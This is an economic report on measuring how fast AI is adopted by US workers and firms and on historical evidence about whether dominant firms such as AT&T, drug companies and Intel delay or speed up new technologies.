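Surveys of AI use often count together people who could use a tool, people who have tried it and people who depend on it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, gives figures from November 2025 that help to separate these groups. The first row below comes from a survey of executives and the others from a survey of workers.

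| Stage | Measure | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Work at a firm that uses language models | 54% |
| Any use | Use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Weekly use | Used it for work at least once in the past week | 35% |
| Daily use | Used it for work daily in the past week | 12% |

The access figure is rough because a firm may give a tool to only one department, and some employees use chatbots without their employer's knowledge. If executives count any kind of AI, the share of workers at firms that use it rises to 78%.

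By May 2026, 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work, but that use accounted for only 6.3% of all work hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). It saved an estimated 2.2% of work hours. The share of hours seems a better guide to AI's economic effect than the share of users, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user.

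Few firms have reorganised their work around AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 18% of firms used AI. Of those, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT, so at most 8% of all firms used it in four or more. Two-thirds of the firms using AI did so only to help with existing tasks, not to replace any or create new ones.

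Employees also describe modest changes. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate. The factories that installed an electric motor but kept the belts similarly changed only part of how they worked.

Polls of the general public disagree even about the early stages. A Pew Research Center report covered by Good Morning America in June 2026 found that 49% of US adults had ever used a chatbot. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May that 65% had used a language model in the past week, and Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) put weekly use at 50% in March. The share who used one in the past week can't exceed the share who have ever used one, so the samples or questions behind the Pew and May figures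 must differ. A trend drawn from those two figures would reflect differences between the polls.

Workplace surveys have the same problem. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup study in which 28% of employees use AI at least weekly. That is lower than the 35% that the survey of workers in the table found almost a year earlier.

### Counting firms

Estimates for firms vary even more. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several of them, including a McKinsey survey and data from Ramp, a business payments company. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

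| Source and date | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | A respondent's organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | nearly 90% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | A firm currently uses AI | 69% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | A US business in Ramp's data paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Census Bureau, Sept–Oct 2026 | A US business used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |

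Much of the difference comes from firm size. According to Allen, 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half the workforce. A survey that counts every firm equally therefore mostly measures small ones. In the McKinsey survey, by contrast, 36% of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The summary of the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, but the data come from Ramp and cover only that company's customers.

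The Census Bureau's figure is the most representative of US businesses, although only about 10% of those it contacts respond. Until November 2025 its survey asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI used in "any of its business functions". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that measured adoption rose from about 10% to about 18% with the new wording. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports another change on 19 October 2026, when the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. Figures collected since then may not be comparable with earlier ones either.

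Willison also gives an example of reading too much into a few surveys. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which AI use at large companies seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. With the survey's new question, use at firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October.

### How fast use is growing

The logistic formula lets us compare growth at different levels of adoption. The figures below for individuals come from Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* and Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The rates assume that adoption levels off at 100%.

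| Measure | Change | Logistic rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| US adults using AI at least six days a week | 8% to 19%, March–August 2026 | 2.4 |
| US adults under 65 using generative AI | 45% to 62%, August 2024–May 2026 | 0.39 |
| US workers using generative AI for work | 33% to 45%, August 2024–May 2026 | 0.29 |
| US firms, old Census question | 3.7% to about 10%, September 2023–late 2025 | about 0.5 |
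| US firms, new Census question | 17.3% to 24.6%, November 2025–October 2026 | 0.50 |

The firms' rate was about the same before and after the wording changed, even though the level jumped. It is half the rate of hybrid corn in Iowa and more than three times that of factory electrification. Near-daily use has grown much faster, but that estimate is based on only five months of data. Epoch AI, which ran those polls with Ipsos, has since changed its questions. According to its *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the highest option is now "5 or more days", so later polls can't extend the series exactly.

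If the firms' rate continued and every firm eventually adopted AI, half of US businesses would use it by about the end of 2028. A curve with a ceiling of 60% fits the same two data points but reaches 50% a year later, and one with a ceiling of 45% never reaches it. The data aren't yet enough to tell which ceiling is right, so a forecast needs some other basis for its ceiling, such as the share of firms with enough office work to benefit.

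Over shorter periods, firms' plans have been fairly accurate. Bonney and colleagues report that firms' answers in the winter survey implied that adoption would reach 22% within six months. The actual share was a little higher by the autumn.

### Whether AI agents will remove the delay

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could change these rates because they might do some of the work of adoption. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They want researchers to ask whether computer simulations or new rules could shorten that delay.

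In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption lags innovation by decades where mistakes are dangerous, and that safety is a major reason. The argument is weaker for uses such as writing marketing slogans, where a mistake does little harm, so a firm can try AI there first and find out how reliable it is.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Today's models take a lot of tedious work to fit into a company, but he expected agents that could join one much like a remote employee, using the same software and instructions. Companies might then skip most of the work of integrating earlier models, and AI's economic effect could jump. A reader commenting on an essay by the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, added that AI systems can copy what they have learned to one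 another in seconds, while people have to be taught one at a time.

Kapoor and colleagues use the label "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence will sweep such obstacles aside, and cite predictions that a century of progress will fit into a few years. The essay they link to, Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), is more careful than that label suggests. Amodei says that slow experiments, scarce data and human institutions limit what intelligence can do, but he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. He and Kapoor's group therefore disagree largely about which obstacles an agent can remove and how soon.

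The need to learn how to use AI may be one reason it spreads slowly. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use AI, even though many of the others do very similar work. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Their column for Equitable Growth reports that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that learning takes time and effort. An agent that needs only an ordinary instruction could reduce that effort considerably.

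Agents would help less where the obstacle is permission. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, compared with the 61% one would predict from their tasks. They handle sensitive records, and a more capable agent doesn't change who may see those records or who is liable for a leak.

So far, the firms' adoption rate favours Kapoor and colleagues, because it has stayed near 0.5 a year while the models have improved greatly. The jump in near-daily use is better evidence for the other side, since people who already have access seem to be using AI much more. If agents remove the delay, the share of work hours should rise quickly from its present 6.3%, and firms should start using AI in many more functions. New firms could also speed up adoption because they have no old way of working to replace. Allen cites studies in which younger firms were especially active users of AI.

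### Ordinary causes of slow adoption

Slow adoption is weak evidence that a dominant firm is holding a technology back. The usual causes have to be ruled out first:

- Cost includes training staff and checking the results as well as the price of the tool. A high price may reflect expensive chips rather than market power.
- Skills take time to build, and an experienced user may get much more from the same tool than a colleague who has just started.
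- Regulation, privacy and liability can keep a useful tool out of some jobs. Adoption should then be low in those jobs whichever company supplies the tool.
- Missing complements are the other things a technology needs to be useful, such as organised data, compatible software or, for factory motors, a different building.
- Some work offers little to gain. Bick and colleagues' survey recorded no AI use for driving trucks or collecting samples from patients.

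Price alone seems unlikely to explain why few small firms use basic AI tools. In the Census data for early October, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine. If price were the main obstacle, the smallest firms would probably use AI least. Price could still matter for agents, which use far more computing than a chatbot answering an occasional question.

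Some causes affect the whole economy. The Economic Innovation Group's essay *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* lists slower workforce growth, regulation, lobbying by established firms, and the slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest. The last two are hard to separate from market power. Ideas may spread slowly because lagging firms lack skills or because leading firms keep them from copying, and either would widen the productivity gap between them.

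Workers in the same occupation can usually buy from the same AI companies at the same prices, so those companies' market power can't easily explain why one accountant uses AI and another doesn't. Market power could still slow adoption by both. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that a few companies' control of data, computing power and models suppresses innovation and slows diffusion, but it doesn't estimate the delay. Measuring the delay would require comparing places or periods in which suppliers offered different terms but customers' skills, rules and equipment were similar.

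## Judging whether a dominant firm is delaying a technology

In 1956 the American telephone monopoly agreed to let anyone in the United States use its existing patents for free. Other firms soon built more on those inventions, but not in telephone equipment, where the monopoly still controlled most of the customers. This is some of the best evidence that a dominant firm can hold a technology back, because we know when the change happened and can compare similar inventions, while most accusations of delay lack one or the other, or both.

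A dominant firm can hold back its own new product, end a rival's project, deny others the patents or customers they need, or persuade a government to block a new technology.

### Profits that a new product would replace

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than an outsider does, because the new product takes sales from the monopolist's existing one. Economists call this the replacement effect, or cannibalisation.

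Suppose an incumbent will earn $80 million from its old product if nothing changes. A better product would cost $50 million to launch. If the incumbent launched it, the new product would earn $100 million, but the old one would earn nothing. If a rival launched it, the rival would earn $60 million and competition would leave the incumbent with $10 million.

| Firm | Profit if it launches | Profit if it does not | Best choice |
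|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent with no likely rival | $50 million | $80 million | Wait |
| Rival | $10 million | $0 | Launch |
| Incumbent that can keep the rival out by launching first | $50 million | $10 million | Launch |

An incumbent that is safe from rivals waits because the new product would cost $50 million and add only $20 million to its earnings. If it expects a rival to enter, it gains $40 million by launching first, four times what the rival would gain. Economists call this motive pre-emption. A large profit from an old product is therefore weak evidence of delay unless something also keeps rivals out.

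### Late incumbents in the hard disk industry

Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) measured both motives among makers of hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998. The industry went through five disk sizes, from 14 inches to 2.5 inches. Only about half of the major incumbents moved to a new size, and those that did moved about two years later than new firms, according to the paper's 2013 working version.

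The study concentrates on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers. It has four steps:

1. Prices and sales show how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, and so how much of its old business an incumbent would lose by selling the new drive.
2. These estimates give the profit a firm could expect from selling the old drive, the new one or both, for any number of competitors.
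3. The dates when firms entered, launched the new drive or left the industry show which launch costs would make those decisions sensible for firms that plan ahead.
4. A simulation replays the industry with one motive removed. To remove cannibalisation, Igami splits each incumbent into two independent firms, one that makes old drives and one that is free to launch new ones.

Cannibalisation explained at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and new firms in launching the new drives. In the 2013 version, the gap would have been 59% wider if firms had ignored the chance to pre-empt rivals. Incumbents were most eager to launch around 1988, just before demand for the drives took off. Once about a dozen firms were selling them, the remaining incumbents had little reason to follow.

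Igami estimated that launching the new drive cost incumbents less than half as much as it cost new firms, which is evidence against the common view that bureaucracy makes incumbents slow. But a new firm's cost includes setting up a business, and it could recover most of that setup cost by selling the business later. Incumbents may therefore still have been worse at developing the drive itself.

The 57% also depends on how well the model describes firms' decisions, since nobody can observe the industry without cannibalisation. More importantly, it measures the incumbents' delay rather than the technology's. Computer makers could buy 3.5-inch drives from new firms while the incumbents hesitated. So the replacement effect delays a technology's spread only to the extent that other firms can't supply it.

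An earlier launch by more firms does not always benefit society either. In one of the 2013 simulations, a broad patent on the new drives, announced in advance, reduced consumers' gains from $128 billion to $110 billion, but total welfare from 1981 to 1998 hardly changed because fewer firms spent money developing much the same product.

### Bell Labs and magnetic recording

Clarence Hickman was an engineer at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the telephone company AT&T. By early 1935, he had a machine about six feet tall in his office that answered the telephone and recorded messages on magnetic tape. AT&T soon ordered the laboratory to stop all research on magnetic tape, according to *Bell Labs and Centralized Innovation* in Communications of the ACM.

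The historian Mark Clark later found Hickman's notebook and the managers' memoranda in the company's archives. The law professor Tim Wu quotes them in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, an excerpt from his 2010 book. Managers feared that the mere possibility of recording a call would "greatly restrict the use of the telephone". They thought business people might worry that a recording could undo a written contract, and other callers might stop discussing indecent or dubious matters, which by one estimate came up in about two-thirds of calls.

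The memoranda are unusually direct evidence of motive, but they don't show how long the delay lasted. Wu's figure of 60 years covers the time until Clark found the notebook. Wu also counts almost 50 years until answering machines sold widely in the 1980s. But Clark and Nielsen (1995) note in *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* that companies offered magnetic answering machines in the United States from 1953. Machines based on the phonograph had been available since the early 1920s, although AT&T's opposition limited them to large firms' private telephone systems.

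The research ban could therefore have delayed the first sale of a magnetic answering machine by at most about 18 years. The actual delay was probably shorter, because those years included much of the Depression and the Second World War. The three decades between the first sale and widespread use need a separate explanation. Two possibilities are AT&T's ban on connecting other companies' equipment, which Smithsonian Magazine describes, and the price of the machines.

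Magnetic recording had also failed earlier, when AT&T had not ordered anyone to stop work on it. The Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen built the first magnetic recorder in 1898, but the American company that made it sold at most about 170. Clark and Nielsen attribute its failure to bad management, the inventors' focus on telephones, and Denmark's distance from the main centres of technology.

A firm that stops its own research can delay a technology for long only if nobody else can do the work. AT&T could not stop German engineers from developing magnetic tape, which reached the United States after World War II. Its control of the telephone network was probably a more effective way to delay the answering machine, because the company could keep customers from using one no matter who made it.

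AT&T also rejected packet switching, the internet's method of sending data in small blocks. The engineer Paul Baran spent years in the 1960s trying to persuade the company, which considered the idea preposterous. AT&T seems to have misjudged the idea rather than feared for its profits. The distinction matters because a firm that thinks an idea won't work has no particular reason to stop others from trying it.

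### Buying a rival's project to end it

In the numerical example, the incumbent could also buy the rival's project and shelve it. The incumbent would keep its $80 million if the product never appeared, so paying $20 million for the project would leave it with $60 million, more than the $50 million from launching first. The rival would also be better off, because it expects to make only $10 million from the project. Customers would not get the new product, because developing it would still cost the incumbent more than the product would add to its income.

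Competition from a start-up normally pushes an incumbent to launch sooner, but an acquisition can remove that pressure. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) gives the example of Questcor, which had a monopoly on a hormone drug for rare conditions, including spasms in infants. In 2013 Questcor bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor and did not develop it.

To find out how common this is, they followed 16,015 drug projects that companies started between 1989 and 2010. About 22% came from firms that other companies later acquired. Nearly a quarter of these acquired projects overlapped with the buyer's own work, meaning the buyer had a drug or project that treated the same condition by the same biological mechanism.

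Many drug projects fail regardless of who owns them, so a high failure rate after an acquisition is weak evidence that the acquisition caused the failures. The study therefore compares the change in development after overlapping acquisitions with the change after ordinary ones. Suppose the share of projects with some development activity in a year falls from 30% to 20% after ordinary acquisitions, and from 30% to 15% after overlapping ones. The study would attribute the extra 5-percentage-point fall to the overlap.

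In the data, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than other acquired projects. The two groups had followed similar patterns before the acquisitions. Most of the difference came from projects that stopped immediately and never resumed, rather than from slower development by the buyers.

Two further patterns are consistent with buyers protecting their profits. The drop was concentrated where the buyer faced few competing drugs and where its own patent had a long time left to run. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the price at which firms must notify US competition authorities, and buyers more often ended development of drugs acquired below that price.

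The evidence counts against three innocent explanations for this result. The result also held for start-ups with a single drug, so buyers keeping only the best of a start-up's projects cannot fully explain it. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and they did not become more productive, which makes it unlikely that buyers mainly wanted the scientists. The projects showed no sign of decline before the purchase, which suggests they were not already failing.

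Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. Economists Incorporated's *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry* describes the evidence as strong but not definitive, and questions how much the effect matters. Only about a fifth of acquired projects continue, and few of those reach patients. If overlap reduced that fifth by 23.4%, about 5 more projects in every 100 would stop, and most of those would probably have failed later.

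Buyouts can also encourage invention, since some founders start a company hoping to sell it. The study therefore leaves open whether killer acquisitions reduce innovation overall. The study is also hard to repeat for computing. Public records let researchers follow a drug from one owner to the next, but a software company can close a start-up's product and still use its code and engineers elsewhere.

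### The 1956 decree that opened Bell's patents

The Bell System consisted of AT&T, its local telephone companies, Bell Labs and the equipment maker Western Electric. In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from the rest. It accused Bell of shutting out other equipment makers by buying only from its own subsidiary and refusing to license patents.

The Defense Department lobbied against breaking up Bell, and the case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. The company stayed intact but had to license all its existing patents for free and stay out of industries other than telecommunications.

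Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied the 7,820 patents, which made up 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. They counted how often other companies' later patents cited these, as a sign that someone had built on the invention, and compared the results with citations to similar patents from other owners.

According to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), citations to the two groups followed the same path until 1956. Bell's patents were then cited more often until about 1960, shortly before many of them expired. This timing makes it unlikely that Bell's inventions were becoming more popular anyway.

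| Citing inventors | Increase in follow-on invention, first five years |
|---|---|
| All outside Bell | 17% |
| Start-ups and individuals | 32% |
| Large, old companies | about 6% |

The 17% amounts to about 1,000 extra citations. Small firms probably benefited most because they find it harder than large ones to negotiate licences.

All of the increase came in fields other than telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was meant to open up. Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A competitor that used a free licence to build a better telephone would therefore have had hardly any customers for it.

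Outside telecommunications, the difficulty of agreeing on licences seems to have been enough for Bell's patents to hold others back. The replacement effect can't explain this, because Bell had no product of its own to protect there. Some of the increase may also have come from barring Bell from other industries, since start-ups there no longer had to fear that it would compete with them.

The effects may have been especially important for computing, because Bell Labs had invented the transistor in 1947. Watzinger and colleagues conclude in a case study that the lawsuit helped the transistor spread faster. Gordon Moore later credited the case with allowing independent chip makers "to really get started". More broadly, patenting in the fields of the licensed patents rose 25% within five years relative to similar fields.

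Bell built less on its own patents after the decree, but this loss was smaller than the gain outside Bell. An ordinary company might have cut its research more, because Bell's regulators set its prices to allow a certain return on its investment, which made it less dependent on income from patents. The decree also covered only existing patents. A rule that made all future inventions free could do much more damage to the incentive to invent.

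### The breakup of Bell in 1984

The government sued again in 1974. Rival long-distance companies and equipment makers still had to go through Bell's local networks to reach customers. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local companies, which became seven independent firms at the start of 1984. These firms had to give all long-distance companies equal access and could not make equipment.

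The new firms no longer had a reason to favour Western Electric. Its share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patenting in technologies Bell had worked on with patenting in similar technologies where it had been inactive. After the breakup, US inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year between 1982 and 1990. The range of technical approaches grew by about 9%.

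After the breakup, which many people had feared would ruin Bell Labs, patenting by Bell's successor companies fell by 24%, or about 107 patents a year, but their number of top inventions did not fall. Other companies' gains were about ten times as large as the loss.

A patent count gives only a rough estimate of how long Bell delayed technology. If every patent represents the same amount of progress and invention could have been 19% faster all along, ten years of progress would have taken 10/1.19 ≈ 8.4 years. On those assumptions, Bell's control delayed progress by about 1.6 years per decade. Some products may have been delayed much longer, and others not at all.

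The estimate assumes that without the breakup, telecommunications would have grown at the same rate as the comparison fields. If opportunities in telecommunications were unusually good in the 1980s, some of the 19% increase would have happened anyway. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that research spending in the industry also jumped after the breakup, so firms did more than file extra patents for the same work. They found a similar increase of about 15% in oil technology after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, which makes a coincidence less likely.

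The two Bell cases together suggest that control of customers mattered more in telephone equipment than control of patents. Free licences did little for equipment makers in 1956, whereas access to customers was followed by a clear rise in invention after 1982. The 17% and 19% are not directly comparable, because the cases are almost 30 years apart and one study mainly counts citations while the other counts patents.

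### Lobbying against a new technology

An incumbent that doesn't control patents or customers can still ask the government to restrict its competitors. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2009) examined how often such lobbying might have slowed the spread of 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. They had no records of how much companies lobbied, so they worked out where lobbying should have been most effective.

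In their model, set out in the 2006 version, a legislature agrees to block a technology if the old industry offers it a contribution of at least

2b(1 − β) + S

Here b is the value of being in power for one period and β is the chance of keeping power after blocking the technology, counted over two later periods. S is the cost of getting round courts and other institutions. Suppose that b is $10 million and the old industry would earn $8 million from one more period without competition:

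- Under a secure military government with weak courts, β might be 0.9 and S $1 million. The price is $3 million, so the industry pays and the new technology waits.
- In a democracy with effective courts, β might be 0.6 and S $4 million. The price is $12 million, more than the delay is worth to the industry.

Lobbying is also pointless if the new technology is so much better that people will buy it despite the restrictions. If many small firms compete in the old industry, their profits will be too small to pay for lobbying. The model therefore predicts that institutions matter most when a new technology competes with a similar older one.

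The data fit this prediction. Military rule, weak courts, less democracy and a legislature with few outside checks slowed technologies with a close predecessor more than they slowed others. The 2006 version also describes resistance to railways in nineteenth-century China and to telephones in Japan under military rule from 1932 to 1945. Both spread faster after the institutions changed.

Countries with weak courts tend to be poorer, and poverty slows the adoption of nearly everything, so the effect of weak courts is often hard to separate from that of poverty in studies of institutions. Comparing technologies that have a predecessor with those that don't addresses this problem, because poverty should affect both kinds alike.

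Something other than lobbying could still cause the difference. If credit is scarce in countries with weak institutions, firms there may spend longer using equipment that still works, as factory owners did with steam engines. That would slow only technologies that replace older ones. The study supports the idea that lobbying delays technology, but its only direct evidence of lobbying is the two historical cases.

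### Whether followers now learn more slowly from leaders

Most of these studies cover one firm or one industry. In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, Akcigit and Ates (2019) argue that across the US economy, knowledge now passes more slowly from leading firms to their competitors. Since about 1980, sales have become more concentrated, profits have taken a larger share of income, and people have started fewer businesses. The gap in output per worker between leading firms and the rest has also widened.

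In one model, two firms compete in each market. If they have the same technology, competition keeps prices low. If one is ahead, it serves the whole market, and the larger its lead, the more it can charge. Both firms spend money on research, and the follower may also catch up by learning from the leader.

A simplified version shows why that chance matters. Suppose that each year a leader emerges in 20% of the evenly matched markets, and that followers catch up in a share c of the others. The share of markets with a leader settles where the two flows are equal:

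share with a leader = 0.20/(0.20 + c)

Half of all markets have a leader if c is 20%, and two-thirds do if c falls to 10%. The economy then has higher profits and larger gaps between firms, even though leaders emerge no more often than before.

The full model also predicts that productivity growth will rise and then fall. At first, evenly matched firms invest more because a lead has become more valuable. Later, more markets have a secure leader and growth slows. US productivity did grow faster from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s and more slowly afterward, although many economists attribute the faster decade to the spread of computers and the internet.

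Akcigit and Ates don't observe c directly. They tried different causes in a larger model, and a fall in c best reproduced the trends, so they infer that c fell. That inference depends on which causes they included and how the model represents them.

*Slowing Business Dynamism and Productivity Growth in the United States* reports other signs that fit this explanation. Patenting has become more concentrated among firms that already own the most patents. Inventors who move to large incumbents earn much more than those who join young firms, but they produce fewer and less important inventions. Large firms may be paying partly to keep good inventors away from competitors. But they may also have inventors work on improvements that are valuable to them and don't lead to notable patents.

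One reply is that the leaders' higher productivity is itself a benefit, even if other firms lag behind. Some economists argue that highly productive "superstar" firms have grown because customers prefer them. Suppose a leader's output per worker rises from 100 to 150 while a follower's rises from 80 to 90. The gap grows from 20 to 60, but both firms become more productive. If customers then move to the leader, average productivity rises further. In retail, large chains replaced many small shops and raised productivity.

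Strong leaders explain a widening gap between leaders and followers better than they explain slow growth. Akcigit and Ates cite research in which overall productivity was weaker in industries where the gap had widened more. If strong leaders were the only cause, one would expect the opposite. However, followers may simply lack the skills to copy leaders.

Other explanations include slower workforce growth, which leaves fewer people to start or staff new firms, and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The economy-wide data make it plausible that established leaders slow the spread of technology, but can't show that any particular firm has done so.

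### Four tests of delay

To show that a particular firm delayed a technology, it helps to have a working version from before the delay ended, a date when the firm's control changed, a comparison market and evidence of intent. The table checks the main cases for each of these.

| Case | Working version | Change of control | Comparison | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic answering machine | Hickman's machine, by 1935 | No clear date | None | AT&T's memoranda |
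| Overlapping drug projects | None; projects still in development | Date of the acquisition | Projects whose buyers had no competing drug | Deals just below the notification price |
| Inventions based on Bell's patents | Bell's own inventions | 1956 decree | Similar patents from other owners | Alleged refusals to license |
| Telephone equipment and long-distance calls | Competitors' products | Breakup agreed in 1982 | Similar technologies that Bell did not work on | Refusals to connect competitors |

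A working version rules out the possibility that the technology wasn't ready. A product that sells well in another country is much better evidence than a prototype, which may be too expensive or unreliable for ordinary customers. Hickman's machine shows that magnetic answering machines were possible in 1935, but it was as tall as a person, so it doesn't show that many people would have bought one.

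The date when a firm lost control of a technology is most useful if someone other than the firm chose it. A firm may give up control voluntarily because the technology no longer matters much, and a court order avoids that problem. Researchers also have to decide when people began to expect the change. Watzinger and Schnitzer count from 1982, when AT&T agreed to its breakup, rather than from 1984, when the breakup took effect.

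The comparison market should have followed the same trend before the change, and the change should not affect it. Suppose two fields each produce 100 patents a year and, after a breakup, inventors who produce five patents a year move from the comparison field to the newly opened one. The opened field now produces 105 and the comparison field 95, so the opened field appears to have gained about 11% relative to the comparison field, although the total hasn't changed.

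Evidence of intent can't replace these measurements. AT&T clearly wanted to keep magnetic recording away from the telephone, but we can't tell from its intent how many years it managed to do so. A firm can also delay a technology without meaning to, as Bell's unused patents outside telecommunications show. Internal documents are most useful when the same slow adoption could have different explanations, such as fear of losing sales or doubt that a product would work.

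With a good comparison market, the logistic formula can turn a difference in adoption into a length of time. Suppose that 20% of firms use a technology where an incumbent controls access and 30% use it in an otherwise similar market. If adoption in both grows at a logistic rate of 0.5 a year towards 100%, the delay is

(1/0.5) × [ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.20/0.80)] ≈ 1.1 years

If the incumbent also lowers the rate of adoption, a single survey will underestimate the eventual delay.

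## Judging whether a dominant firm is speeding up or redirecting a technology

Between 1993 and 2004, Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimated that without AMD, Intel would have improved its chips about 4% faster, but customers would have been about $12 billion a year worse off because Intel would have charged more. A dominant firm can also change which ideas researchers pursue, so a technology may advance quickly in one direction while other directions get little attention.

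### Schumpeter's case for large firms

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that innovation depends on profits that perfect competition would remove. Suppose a new chip costs $100 million to develop and earns $60 million a year until rivals copy it. If they copy it after one year, the developer loses $40 million, so a firm that expects this will not develop the chip. If they take three years, the developer gains $80 million.

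Schumpeter also thought that large firms find research easier to fund. Outsiders can't easily judge a risky project, so banks may refuse to lend even for a good one. A firm with secure profits can use them to pay for such a project, as AT&T did at Bell Labs. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, point out that this argument requires imperfect financial markets, since otherwise a small firm with a good idea could borrow or sell shares. They cite supporting evidence from a study of US price-fixing cartels. Member firms innovated more while the cartels operated than after prosecutors ended them, apparently because the extra profits relieved a shortage of money.

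Griffith and Van Reenen's earlier work with Richard Blundell found that, within British industries, the firms with the largest market shares innovated most and gained more stock market value from an innovation than smaller firms did. But industries that became more competitive also produced more innovations. The largest firm may therefore be the best innovator in its industry even if the industry as a whole would innovate more with more competition.

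### The inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, combined Schumpeter's argument with the opposing replacement effect. In their model, two firms compete in each market, and an invention moves a firm one step ahead. No firm can get further ahead than that, because its rival automatically learns the older technology. Competition then has two effects:

- If the firms are level, competition reduces what they earn, so each has more to gain from moving ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect.
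- If one firm is behind, competition reduces what it would earn after catching up, so it does less research.

Let π be a leader's profit and h the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying, without any research. The strength of competition, Δ, is the share of π that a level firm gains by moving ahead. It is 0.5 if level firms collude fully and split a leader's profit, and 1 if a price war leaves them nothing. If firms value future profits as much as present ones, their research rates are

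level firm: n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

laggard: n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

Stronger competition raises n₀ and lowers n₋₁. Level markets then acquire a leader sooner, and laggards take longer to catch up, so more markets end up in the state where competition discourages research. The table shows the result for π = 0.5 and h = 0.3.

| | Full collusion (Δ = 0.5) | Moderate competition (Δ = 0.725) | Price war (Δ = 1) |
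|---|---|---|---|
| Research rate of each level firm | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Research rate of a laggard | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Share of markets with a leader | 58% | 67% | 73% |
| Total rate of advance, including copying | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.790 |

The total is highest in the middle, which gives the inverted U, but with these values the peak is only about 2% above either extreme.

To test the model, Aghion and colleagues used data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low an industry's average profit margin was. In their fitted curve, patenting peaks at a margin of about 5% and is about 36% lower at a margin of 10% and about 31% lower at a margin of 1%. These differences are far larger than those in the numerical example, so the model explains why patenting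 rises and then falls better than it explains by how much.

Successful innovation can raise a firm's margin, so a correlation between the two doesn't show which caused the other. Aghion and colleagues therefore also used changes in competition caused by privatisation, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority, and still found the inverted U.

### Attempts to reproduce the curve

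The original test on the British data fitted a quadratic curve, which has to turn down somewhere. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the data with a curve that could also level off or keep rising. He still found a probability above 99% that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. But this result depends on assuming that all 17 industries follow a curve of the same shape, and Gelman remained concerned about using patents to measure innovation and profit margins to measure competition.

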